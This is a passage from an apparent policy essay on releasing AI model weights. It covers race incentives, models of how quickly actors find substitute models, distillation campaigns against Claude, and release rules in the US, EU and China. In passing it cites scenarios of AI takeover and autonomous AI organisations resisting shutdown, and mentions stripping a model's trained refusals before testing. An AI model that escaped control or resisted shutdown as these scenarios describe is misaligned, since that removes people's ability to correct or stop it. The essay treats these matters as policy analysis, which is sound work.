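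Openness can also be a competitive move. Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, assume that a developer gains something by opening its model, such as outside improvements and easier recruitment, but that its rivals gain from it too. Each developer cares about its position relative to the best of the others:

payoff = own position − best rival's position

Suppose three developers have scores of 10, 9 and 4. A developer that opens its model gains 2 points. Each rival gains 3 points if the leader opens its model, or 1 point if another developer does. If the leader opened its model, it would lose its one-point lead. If the developer in last place opened its model, it would move to 6 and the leader to 11, cutting the gap between them from six points to five. Mladenovic and colleagues conclude that developers who are far behind have the most reason to open their models when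 everyone else's are closed.

They don't model safety or disasters, but the same numbers can be used in the race model. If the last developer opens its model, the top two move from 10 and 9 to 11 and 10, so the gap that lets the leader take precautions is still 1. If the second developer opens its model, it and the leader both reach 11, and the gap disappears. So a release by a distant follower may hardly affect the race, while a release by a close rival could make it much more dangerous. This result depends on who learns from the release, which is an assumption built into the invented numbers.

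Open models might also make it less profitable to race. The forum post *how do open ai models affect incentive to race* assumes that a closed developer earns money in proportion to how much better its model is than the best free one. Suppose its model has a quality of 10, and an upgrade would raise that to 14. If the best free model stays at 6, the upgrade increases the developer's advantage from 4 to 8. If the free model reaches 12, the old closed model earns nothing and the upgraded one has an advantage of 2. The upgrade is then worth 2 instead of 4, so the developer has less reason to pay for it.

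A commenter on the original post points out that a developer may care much more about being slightly ahead than about being far ahead, in which case a strong free model would push it to keep improving its own. The developer in the example has to upgrade or lose all its customers, and a company with large debts may find avoiding that loss more urgent than the chance of a bigger profit. The direction of the effect is therefore uncertain.

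### Which owners count in which story

The at-least-one formula applies when a single reckless owner could cause the failure without help, provided n counts only people with a capable enough model and the means to use it. Thousands of extra owners could greatly raise the chance of this kind of failure, even if none has a model near the frontier, because the victims' defences may be no better than they were a year ago.

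A war like the one in Critch's Flash War needs two owners, so the chance of war depends on the number of pairs. There are n(n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs among n countries, which is one pair for two countries and 45 for ten. With an illustrative 0.1% chance of war a year for each pair, the chance of at least one war a year rises from 0.1% to about 4.4%. But this applies only to countries with automated arsenals that threaten each other, so a firm that runs its accounts on a downloaded model doesn't add a dangerous pair.

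One strong competitor may be enough to make a firm in the Production Web scenario automate. In the standard economic model of price competition, two identical sellers drive the price down to cost, and adding a third doesn't lower it further. Real markets usually need more than two sellers for this to happen, but the pressure still comes from rivals that can serve the firm's customers at least as well as it does. Five such rivals would probably force the firm to automate, and adding 5,000 weaker ones would change little.

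Gradual disempowerment depends more on how much work AI does than on how many parties own it. If three providers' models did 60% of a country's paid work and 5,000 private copies did another 2%, removing the private copies would leave human workers in almost the same position.

Weak owners matter more if the strong ones stop using AI. Suppose the firms with 95% of a market agree to put people back in charge, and 5,000 small firms with the other 5% refuse. A few of the small firms could undo the agreement if they had enough hardware to serve the customers who moved to them.

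## Whether withholding weights reduces the number of owners

Withholding a model's weights stops people from downloading it, but some will find a substitute. They might download a foreign developer's model, steal the weights, or train their own model on the withheld model's answers. Withholding changes little if everyone finds a substitute quickly, but if some people do and others rarely find one, it changes both the number of owners and who they are.

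### How long people wait

Commey models this wait and divides the people affected into three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, have the money and skill to look for another route. Opportunistic adversaries would misuse a model if it were easy to get but wouldn't go to much trouble for it. Distributed defenders are the many software maintainers and organisations that would use the model to protect themselves and others.

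Sophisticated adversaries and defenders each wait a random time for a substitute that is good enough for their purpose. Commey assumes exponential waiting times, which means that the chance of finding a substitute in the next month is the same however long someone has already waited. If λ is the rate at which a group finds substitutes, the average wait is 1/λ years, and after t years

share still without a substitute = e^(−λt)

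where e is about 2.718. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so their average waits are about 1.05 and 1.43 years. After one year of withholding, about 61% of the adversaries and 50% of the defenders have a substitute.

Releasing the model gives it to everyone at once, but this makes a difference only to those who would otherwise still be waiting. If the model gives its user q units of useful capability, the expected amount that release adds by time t, compared with withholding, is

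added capability = q × e^(−λt)

With q set at 1 for everyone, release adds 0.39 units for a sophisticated adversary and 0.50 for a defender after one year. After three years, it adds only 0.06 and 0.12. Opportunistic users have a rate close to zero, so release adds nearly the whole unit for them at either date. At these rates, withholding delays defenders more than sophisticated adversaries, but it almost completely keeps the model from opportunistic users.

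Adversaries can gain more than defenders from a model's release if defenders find substitutes faster. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 a year and defenders at 1.5, and after a year release adds about 3.7 times as much capability to adversaries as to defenders. Adversaries can also gain more if the model is much more useful to them than to defenders.

When a group has several independent routes to a substitute, its overall rate of obtaining one is the sum of the rates for each route. Suppose the adversaries' rate of 0.95 consists of 0.40 from distillation and 0.55 from everything else. Ending distillation entirely would reduce the share with a substitute after a year from 61% to 42%. Closing one route therefore helps, but much less than if there were no others.

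### Counting the owners

Commey calculates capability, but the same formula can also count owners. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 strong actors find substitutes at a rate of 0.95 a year, and a million other people and firms do so at a rate of 0.05. All of them could run the model if they had it. The table shows how many would have the model or a substitute.

| | Strong actors | Everyone else |
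|---|---|---|
| Immediate release | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Withheld for 1 year | 61 | 49,000 |
| Withheld for 3 years | 94 | 139,000 |
| Withheld for 5 years | 99 | 221,000 |

If weights are withheld for a year, most strong actors still have a substitute, but 95% of weaker actors do not. This would matter a great deal if any owner could cause a catastrophe alone. If each weaker actor with a model had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, the chance of at least one would be about 63% with a million owners and 5% with 49,000.

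Withholding weights would help much less with a race. Sixty-one strong actors would still be far too many to reach an agreement easily, and the leading ones probably train their own models anyway.

By the fifth year, the withheld model would be far behind the best available, so the last row matters mainly for old capabilities that remain dangerous, such as help with making a virus.

The rate of 0.05 is the most important assumption in the table. It is plausible for people who would have to steal a model or train one, but it is far too low if another developer publishes an equally good model.

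### Four release policies

Commey also compares four policies. With controlled access, the developer keeps the weights and decides who may use the model. With a defender-first window, selected defenders get the model before the public does. Under the other two policies, the developer publishes the weights immediately, with either default safeguards or minimal restrictions. Each policy's score is the benefits of access, minus the harm from attacks and misuse, minus a one-time penalty because nobody can recall published weights.

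Under Commey's starting assumptions, a defender-first window of 1.72 years scores best at −1.067, narrowly ahead of open weights with safeguards at −1.112. Controlled access scores −1.459 and minimally restricted weights score −1.955. Commey capped the window at two years and the result is close to that cap, so the 1.72-year length is not a recommendation.

A window helps only if the selected defenders protect their systems before adversaries find a substitute. For a window of τ years, in which defenders finish their work at a rate of μ a year and adversaries find substitutes at a rate of λ,

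chance of a head start = μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The starting assumptions, with μ at 2.5, give about a 72% chance of success. If defenders worked at a rate of 0.5 and adversaries found substitutes at a rate of 4, a one-year window would succeed only 11% of the time, and lengthening the window would hardly help. For example, a hospital that gets a model early but takes two years to repair its software gains little from the head start.

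Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of values for thirteen inputs. Open weights with safeguards scored best in 43.6% of them, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose for the inputs, and nobody has shown that all the combinations are equally likely, so they are not probabilities that each policy is right. Controlled access scored best in only 7.7% of combinations when the ranges were narrower, but in 32.3% when they were wider, almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4%.

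The level of opportunistic misuse had a particularly large effect. Controlled access came out ahead in 2.5% of the combinations in the lowest quarter of the misuse range and 38.2% in the highest. How quickly adversaries found substitutes mattered less. Controlled access came out ahead in 25.3% of combinations when they were slowest and 12.9% when they were fastest. So even when strong adversaries soon get a substitute, a developer may have good reason to withhold a model to limit misuse by everyone else.

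Commey, the preprint's only author, chose its inputs to illustrate the argument, not to match measurements. Nobody has measured how long adversaries or defenders wait. The preprint also treats a substitute AI model as either adequate or useless, although a weaker one might help someone find software flaws without being able to carry out a whole attack. It covers attackers and defenders but not firms that automate because their competitors do, so its scores are a poor guide to the risk of a race.

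### If another developer publishes

The simplest substitute for withheld weights is another developer's open-weight model. DeepSeek published its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, along with six smaller versions, so no American company could keep that level of capability scarce by withholding its own weights. In July 2026 Moonshot opened hosted access to Kimi K3 and published the weights eleven days later. Commey notes that OpenAI, by contrast, took 264 days to publish the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model released in stages.

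An open substitute can also be much cheaper to use. Commey reports the UK AI Security Institute's estimates of what it costs to run a model for 100 million tokens while it tries to break into a simulated network. At advertised prices, this cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures don't measure how well each model did, and a real attacker would have other expenses. But people who could never have afforded the original may be able to afford a model that is slightly worse and 70 times cheaper.

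A rival's release doesn't fit Commey's assumption that people find substitutes independently, because it supplies everyone on the same day. Suppose a comparable open model appears four months after the developer in the earlier example decides to withhold its own. Just before that release, 27 of the strong actors and about 17,000 of the others have a substitute, and the release gives one to all the rest. Withholding has still kept about 983,000 people waiting, but only for four months, which is about the current capability lag.

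Developers often defend a release by arguing that someone else will publish a similar model anyway. Suppose five developers each have an independent 50% chance of publishing such a model within a year. The chance that at least one does is about 97%. If one developer withholds its model, the chance falls only to about 94%, so that developer can truthfully say its own decision hardly matters.

But all five developers can make the same argument, and if they all act on it, the release it predicts will happen. If all five agreed to withhold their models, and each had only a 5% chance of breaking the agreement, the chance of a release would be about 23%. The argument is therefore a much better reason for one developer not to withhold its model alone than for developers or governments not to seek an agreement. It is also weaker when there are few developers. If there were only two, each with a 50%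 chance of releasing its model, one could cut the chance of a release from 75% to 50% by withholding.

The developers' decisions aren't fully independent. A company that has fallen behind may publish its model because the leaders have kept theirs closed. In that case, the leaders' restraint would hasten a release that makes their restraint pointless. A company might also hold back because a respected competitor did. The calculation can't show which effect is stronger.

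A four-month delay may also be useful, at least for fixing software. Some substitutes arrive late or never, so a developer that publishes its weights because it expects a rival to release a similar model may be wrong.

Commey considers a state that already has an equally good model. Withholding another model's weights would not change that state's capability and may deprive defenders of a useful tool. Preventing opportunistic misuse could still justify withholding them, but limiting that state could not.

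### Stolen weights

A thief who copied the weights would have the same model as the developer without paying to train it. Commey lists theft and leaks among the routes to a substitute but doesn't estimate how often either succeeds. Public accusations against Chinese developers in 2026 mostly concern distillation. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) says an April memo by Michael Kratsios, a White House science adviser, is about foreign entities breaking into American networks to extract models. But in the passage PC Gamer quotes from the memo, Kratsios accuses them of campaigns "to distil US frontier AI systems".

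The size of a model's weights alone wouldn't prevent their theft. Kimi K3's published file is about 1.56 terabytes, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider. An AI developer presumably guards its weights much more carefully than most companies guard their records, so this case is weak evidence of how likely such a theft is.

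Anthropic's report also describes criminals who stole a company's key to a hosted AI service and used it to attack other organisations for about three weeks. The thieves could use the model but had no copy of its weights, so cancelling the key could still cut them off. If they had stolen the weights instead, they would have become uncontrolled owners.

A theft might add one owner or millions. An intelligence agency would probably keep the weights to itself, since publishing them would help its rivals and reveal the theft. Someone who stole a model to embarrass its developer might post it online, which would have the same effect on the number of owners as an open release.

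### Distillation

A developer can distill a stronger model without stealing its weights. The developer asks the stronger model a very large number of questions, then trains its own model to give similar answers. Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but most closed developers forbid customers from distilling theirs.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said it had identified the companies from internet addresses, data attached to the requests and other technical evidence, in some cases with confirmation from other companies. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's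 campaign, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to that model within 24 hours.

*Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026) reports that OpenAI had made similar accusations earlier that month in a memo to a congressional committee. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI accused Moonshot again at the end of September. By then Anthropic had attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese developers. It counted more than 151 million exchanges by Alibaba and 23 million by Moonshot between May and July, and 12.1 million by DeepSeek in two weeks of July.

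None of the three accused companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the February allegations. After US officials later accused Moonshot of distilling American models to make Kimi K3, researchers pointed to the lack of evidence, and some credited the model's own technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued an advisory against six Chinese companies. It lists the American models each company targeted, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and said developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in a Chinese state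 newspaper, adds that the advisory provided no evidence.

Anthropic's counts come from its own records, which outsiders can't check, and the company gains if governments restrict its Chinese competitors. The ministry has an equally clear interest, and in replying that distillation is common, it didn't answer the charge that the companies used false accounts. Large-scale distillation probably took place, but it is much less clear how much it contributed to the resulting models.

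SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* warns that benchmark scores can't separate the effect of distillation from that of Chinese engineering. SCSP is an American think tank that wants stronger action against distillation. The paper puts Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 158 on Epoch AI's capability index and Claude Fable 5 at 163. Without access to Claude's answers, K3 might have scored 157 or 145, and the published evidence can't rule out either.

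Anthropic and the White House both say that distilled models fall short of the originals. A distilled model can still be dangerous, though the gap may be reassuring about which country leads. In its September report, Anthropic says its own research found that distillation can help a model acquire dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects, and that the original's safeguards don't carry over.

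Withholding the weights doesn't prevent distillation, because distillers need only hosted access. Anthropic says it saw no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the public can't use. This suggests that a developer can prevent distillation by withholding public access to the model, though it would lose most of its customers.

Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, doubts that milder restrictions will work. Chinese users can't buy Claude directly, so resellers supply it through disguised accounts, often at 70–90% below the official price. The customers include professors, students, programmers and hobbyists. Some resellers also sell records of customers' exchanges with Claude to developers, who can use them for distillation. Uren thinks the June export controls on Fable 5 probably would have stopped distillation, but only because they stopped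 nearly everyone from using the model.

Anthropic's later safeguards may prove him too pessimistic. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026), Anthropic said in October that the safeguards had left distillers with 90–99% less data in early results. This is the company's own claim, and distillers have had little time to adapt.

Resellers can also weaken a developer's control over a hosted model in practice. Anthropic can close any account it identifies, but it says that one network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced each account Anthropic banned with a new one. A student who buys Claude through a reseller still depends on Anthropic's servers, so a complete shutdown would cut off the student even though a ban on Chinese customers did not.

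### Whether substitutes need someone else's open release

Even if no one publishes weights, the strong actors in the earlier count can get a substitute for an open-weight model, while most of the million others can only rent one. The table compares their options.

| Substitute | Who can obtain it | Whether someone has to publish weights |
|---|---|---|
| Another developer's open-weight model | Anyone with the hardware | Yes |
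| A newly trained model | Developers, rich companies and some states | No, but published weights make it much cheaper |
| A distilled model | Organisations that can train a model | No, but other people need a release to get copies |
| Stolen weights | Skilled thieves, including states | No, unless the thief shares them |
| Access through a reseller | Anyone who can pay | No, but the developer can still shut the model down |

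Distillation can be combined with open weights, because a company needs a model to train on a stronger model's answers. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax can all train their own models, but The Tech Portal's *Anthropic says Chinese AI firms, including DeepSeek, 'distilled' Claude* (2026) says that they have also benefited from open weights such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. It doesn't say how, so this is weak evidence that the three companies needed those weights. A small company with no model of its own would almost certainly have to start from published weights.

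A distilled model has one owner until its developer publishes the weights. If Moonshot did release a Kimi model with some abilities copied from Claude, anyone with enough hardware could download a model with those abilities, even though Anthropic withheld Claude's weights. Anthropic likewise warns that publishing distilled models multiplies the danger. If Moonshot had kept the model private, the distillation would have added no new owner, since Moonshot was already a developer. It might still have made a race more dangerous by bringing Moonshot closer to the leaders.

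If open release ended completely, new developers could still train on the output of closed models, as long as those models kept answering questions. Kembery gives the example of Microsoft's small Phi models, which learned partly from textbook-style questions written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. One of them matched or beat open models about twice its size on some tests.

If only one developer withheld its weights, nearly everyone could soon download a comparable model from another. If all the leading developers withheld theirs, the number of uncontrolled owners would probably stay low for several years. It would eventually rise because training costs keep falling, which Commey's constant rates don't account for. Any organisation that could afford to train such a model could also publish it.

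## What different release rules would do to each story

In late 2026 most developers could still publish a model's weights without asking permission, but this may not last. On 16 October the Chinese government proposed export controls that cover the weights of the country's strongest models, and on 3 December DeepSeek published a policy under which it might withhold some of its own weights. Chinese companies have released the strongest open-weight models since 2025, according to the Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese*, so the proposal and the policy may affect the number of uncontrolled owners more than any US or EU rule.

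### Release at the developer's discretion

In January 2025 the Biden administration put export controls on the weights of the most powerful models, but exempted published weights. *The Open Weight Paradox* quotes the Commerce Department's reasoning that the benefits of publishing "currently outweigh the risks". *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, criticized the exemption for giving countries that disliked the controls a reason to publish. A model trained on controlled American chips was itself subject to the controls unless its weights were public. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025.

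American law on published weights has changed little since. Cheung and Wang write in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that the United States has no legal tools for regulating weights once they are public, and that Beijing's support for open models takes advantage of this. According to Lawfare, a national security law site, the June order against Anthropic was the first time the United States applied export controls to an AI model instead of the chips that train it. But the order worked because Anthropic's models ran on its own servers.

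Without a law, each developer makes the decision itself. One company may test its model at length while its competitors publish similar ones with no comparable tests, as Özcan and colleagues complained about the gpt-oss release. The Manhattan Institute, which wants more American open models, complains that American releases are voluntary and one-off, so businesses can't plan around them and choose Chinese models instead.

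### Testing before release

The EU's AI Act is the nearest thing to a testing rule already in force. It exempts developers of free and open-source general-purpose models from some of the documentation that other developers must supply, although they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of those models must test them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents, but they don't need permission to publish.

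ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twice the European threshold.

Other proposals would tie publication more closely to assessment results. *Beyond the Binary* recommends choosing among several degrees of openness based on a risk assessment. Leading American developers want Congress to protect them from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including theft and distillation. The Manhattan Institute proposes giving them this protection in exchange for publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model has passed an independent evaluation. This would probably increase the number of owners while giving them independently checked models.

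A test before publication is useful only if it measures what owners could do with the model. CNAS (2026), a think tank that favours tighter controls on Chinese AI, reports that when CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, asked one DeepSeek model for help with hacking and online scams, it complied with every request, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. Such compliance is a serious fault in a hosted model but matters less in an open-weight one, because owners can remove its refusals. The test should therefore start by removing the refusals, as OpenAI's test did.

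### Delay, with early access for defenders

Moonshot opened hosted access to Kimi K3 eleven days before publishing its weights, which was a kind of delayed release. But attackers could use the hosted model as soon as defenders could, which a defender-first window would prevent.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos, announced in April 2026, shows why someone might want to restrict a model's release. It found hundreds of vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser and decades-old flaws in other widely used software, according to the R Street Institute's *Model Panic*. Anthropic restricted access to it. R Street, which opposes limits on open models, argues that the restriction didn't contain the capability for long. It asks whether restricting one supplier controls a capability or only determines who can get it easily and who has to look elsewhere.

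Controlling who can easily get the weights may still be worthwhile, because the opportunistic users in Commey's model rarely look elsewhere. But a short delay won't stop them, because they can download the weights as soon as it ends.

### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek's policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026), the company will sort its unreleased models into three levels by comparing them with other developers' models. It will compare them separately for each kind of risk, so a model with a mediocre overall score could still be at the top level for cyberattacks.

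| Level | The model's ability in the relevant area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | A safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Further risk analysis, safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Committee approval, and a written assessment showing a sufficient margin of safety |

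If DeepSeek can't show that margin for an L3 model, it could delay publication, substitute another version or limit some of the model's abilities, according to Inc. Russia. It could also keep selling hosted access. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) explains that DeepSeek approves hosted access and weights separately and hasn't announced that it will close any particular model. DeepSeek still says it is committed to open weights.

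Before publishing weights, DeepSeek will test the model without the filters on its hosted service, since those filters don't come with a download. This is sensible, but refusals trained into the weights would still work during the test. Unless DeepSeek also retrains the model to remove those refusals, its test will be less demanding than OpenAI's.

The ethics committee will have at least seven members, drawn from DeepSeek's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. Some members will therefore be deciding whether to hold back a product that their own team built or has to sell. The committee may invite outside experts when necessary. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, points out that it is not yet clear whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit.

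The levels also change over time. If Alibaba publishes a stronger model, the ceiling for L1 rises, and a DeepSeek model that needed the committee's approval in January may not need it in June. Özcan and colleagues made this objection to OpenAI's comparison with existing models. DeepSeek could reasonably defend any single release by saying that a model weaker than one already available adds little danger, but that reasoning would let every developer follow the least careful one.

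Since open models are about four months behind closed ones overall, most DeepSeek models will probably be L1 or L2 in most areas. Biology may be an exception because the lag there seems much shorter, so an open model could reach L3 in biology long before it led the general rankings. DeepSeek's policy might therefore restrict the weights most useful to someone making a virus.

A rule against releasing models that help with weapons or resist shutdown would do much less about a race between firms than about those two dangers, because a model that can replace most of a company's staff may do neither.

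### China's draft export controls

In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called on the world to encourage open source and openness in AI. He then called for security and control, as Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* Some observers took the call for openness as a promise to keep publishing weights, but Webster concluded that Beijing wanted both openness and control and hadn't decided how to balance them. Shortly before the speech, the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, and the options went as far as barring public release (CNAS, 2026).

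Webster thought Beijing was more likely to restrict open models because of a threat of cyberattacks on Chinese interests than out of fear of dissidents. He doubted the second motive because the government already monitors the platforms on which dissidents would have to organise. When the export controls appeared in October, a ministry spokesperson did cite attacks on critical infrastructure, defence industries and government systems, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

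The draft would require a licence to export the weights of any model that passed one of three thresholds:

- at least 10²⁶ computing operations in training
- at least 2 trillion parameters, or weights
- a place in the world's top ten for performance, usage or certain other measures

It would completely ban exports of AI that is very good at hacking, escaping from a restricted test environment or copying itself, and of models trained on the most sensitive category of data, according to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*. The resulting system would resemble the one Cheung and Wang predicted in August, with basic models unrestricted, frontier models under review and the most sensitive ones confined to China.

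Only the second and third thresholds would matter soon. According to ChinaTalk, no released Chinese model had reached 10²⁶ operations by 20 October, while four had passed 2 trillion weights, including Kimi K3. But a developer could design a model with just fewer weights than the limit.

The size threshold is also an odd way to limit the danger from reckless individuals, because it would restrict the models that the fewest people can run. At 4 bits per weight, a model with 2 trillion weights takes up 1 terabyte, so it needs at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The threshold makes more sense if the worry is foreign companies and armies. The ban on hacking models is better suited to the danger from individuals, since it depends on what a model can do.

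It is uncertain how much any of this would reduce open release. The government has promised streamlined procedures, such as automatic licences, for exports of open-source AI. Colville says the key question is whether these will be extra paperwork or a new means of control. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, a later CNAS paper, treats the draft as a possible shift in Beijing's attitude. Chinese companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since 16 October, even before a final rule. ChinaTalk notes that the registration form includes a question that may be aimed at publishing weights.

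The draft would treat hosted access more leniently. According to Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, the ministry said that some services offered through websites, apps and programming interfaces would be outside the controls. A Chinese company that ran a listed model on its own servers abroad might also qualify for an automatic licence. The draft would therefore favour arrangements in which the Chinese developer can still cut off its foreign customers. It might reduce the number of uncontrolled owners abroad without reducing how many foreigners use Chinese AI.

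### Hosted access only, and bans on foreign models

Anthropic already offers its models only through hosted access. If every developer had to do the same, new uncontrolled owners could emerge only through theft, new training or special arrangements such as the Pentagon's.

This would cost customers money and also give them less control over their records. In January 2026 a federal judge ordered OpenAI to give news organisations 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, for a copyright case. The Atlantic Council uses the order to show that a provider holds its customers' records and may have to hand them over. A law firm or a foreign ministry might reasonably prefer to run its own copy of a model.

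Foreign customers also worry about access to American models. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) lists Washington's "erratic" decisions about access to advanced models among the obstacles to selling American AI abroad. Within two days of the June order, Z.ai and the city government of Rio de Janeiro had each published an open model, according to Lawfare, and a Japanese developer was advertising one that carried no risk of export controls. The order gave these models a selling point but didn't cause them to be built, since all three developers must have begun work before it.

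A ban on foreign models restricts the people who use them. In July the White House was reportedly considering putting Chinese developers on the Entity List, which would have required Americans to get a licence before using their models, according to GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026). Rogin and Frankel write in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* that officials mostly agreed the models were a threat but disagreed about what to do. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, said the United States should compete by leading on open source.

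A congressional report in November took a similar position. It recommended chip controls, action against distillation and support for American open-weight models, according to *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026). In August, 60% of American requests through OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The report's investigators questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's maker, which all said they chose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility.

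A ban that moved such companies to American open-weight models would change their supplier but not the number of owners. A ban would reduce the number of uncontrolled owners only if companies running private copies moved to closed models.

### The rules and the stories

The table compares each rule with letting developers decide whether to release their models. It assumes that every leading developer in every country obeys the rule, except for the ban on foreign models, which one country can impose alone. It shows the direction of each effect but gives no probabilities, because the size of each effect depends on things that haven't been measured, such as how quickly different people find substitutes.

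| Rule | Competing automated firms | Conflict between states | Autonomous organisations started by small owners | One reckless owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's discretion | Starting point: rivals push firms to automate, and rich firms can run their own copies | Starting point: strong states train their own models | Starting point: a founder with hardware needs no supplier's consent | Starting point: releases reach people who could never train a model |
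| Mandatory testing | Little change: business software passes | No change: armies needn't publish | Lower risk if tests cover self-copying and resistance to shutdown | Lower risk if tests find the danger |
| Delay, with early access for defenders | Little change: firms get the model slightly later | Little change: strong states don't wait for releases | Slightly lower risk: faults may appear while the developer can still withdraw the model | Lower risk from hacking, because defenders can repair software; little change in biology |
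| Withholding above a capability level | Slightly lower risk: suppliers can switch off the best models, but older copies remain | Little change: only weaker states lose a source | Lower risk if the level excludes models able to run such an organisation | Lower risk, mainly from people with little money or skill |
| Hosted access only | Lower risk if someone uses the off switch early, though firms still compete | Unclear: weaker states lose a source but have more reason to build their own | Much lower risk at first, because a supplier can close the account | Lower risk from outsiders, but a reckless supplier could do more harm |
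| Ban on foreign models | Little change: firms change supplier | Little change: the rival state keeps its models | Little change: founders can work elsewhere | Almost no change: attackers can ignore the ban |

Release rules would affect autonomous organisations most, because their founders are too small to train a model. Under a hosted-only rule, the supplier in Production Web 1d could still switch them off in the first few months. But withholding only the best models might not help, because an organisation that bargains by email and rents its own servers could perhaps run on a model people have already downloaded.

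Competing firms would have much the same reasons to automate under any of these rules. Mandatory testing might encourage automation a little if companies trusted tested models with more work.

The most important effect of release rules on states may be indirect. If open weights are irrelevant to an army with its own model, as Amodei argues, then so are rules about them. But two governments that wanted to agree to stop using advanced AI for a while would find it easier if all the strong models were on servers they could inspect, though hosted access wouldn't give either government a reason to agree.

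### When one country restricts and another releases

The weights of a comparable model become available to everyone on the earliest date that any developer publishes them:

first release = the earliest of (planned date + delay) across all developers

Suppose a Chinese developer is about to publish a model, and an American developer will publish an equally good one in four months. A Chinese rule that delayed the first model by a year would keep the capability from the public for only four months. An American rule that delayed the second by six months alone would not delay public access, since the Chinese model would already be out. With both rules, the public would wait ten months for the American model, and the Chinese one would follow two months later.

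A rule restricting open releases would do more in either country if the other had one too. At present an American rule on its own would do little, because Chinese developers publish the strongest open models and American developers already withhold their best ones. A Chinese rule on its own could do more, at least until another developer caught up.

American policy might then shorten the wait. The congressional report, the Manhattan Institute and the Atlantic Council all recommend that the United States or its allies produce better open models, partly out of concern about dependence on China. If Beijing stopped the releases, American developers would have a chance to win the customers who had relied on them. In the example, an American company that rushed to publish after one month would undo most of the Chinese rule's effect.

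China's draft doesn't seem designed to support joint restraint either. It regulates what leaves the country, so a model too dangerous to export might still be available to China's companies and army. According to FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), the idea followed the American controls on Anthropic's models. If both governments keep their best models at home, they may reduce the number of owners abroad while making each other more suspicious.

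### Weights that are already public

No new rule would delete the copies of Kimi K3 that people have downloaded. A government could ban companies from using them, but it couldn't find every copy.

China's draft rule exempts technology that is already public, so its controls wouldn't apply to the published version of Kimi K3, even though the model has more than 2 trillion weights. ChinaTalk points out that this gives developers a reason to release their largest models before the rule becomes final. That reason is strongest for a company whose model might fail a later review. The American rule of 2025 created a similar incentive by exempting whatever developers published. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the strongest open one.

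DeepSeek's L1 follows the same pattern. In all three cases, what developers may do next depends partly on the strongest weights already published. A single careless release can therefore loosen the rules for everyone else, even in countries where that release would have been illegal. A rule could avoid this by using a fixed standard, such as whether a model gives a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon. But it would then forbid some releases that add nothing to what people can already download, and developers would complain, with some reason, that they were losing customers for no gain in safety.

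### Fewer suppliers and more power

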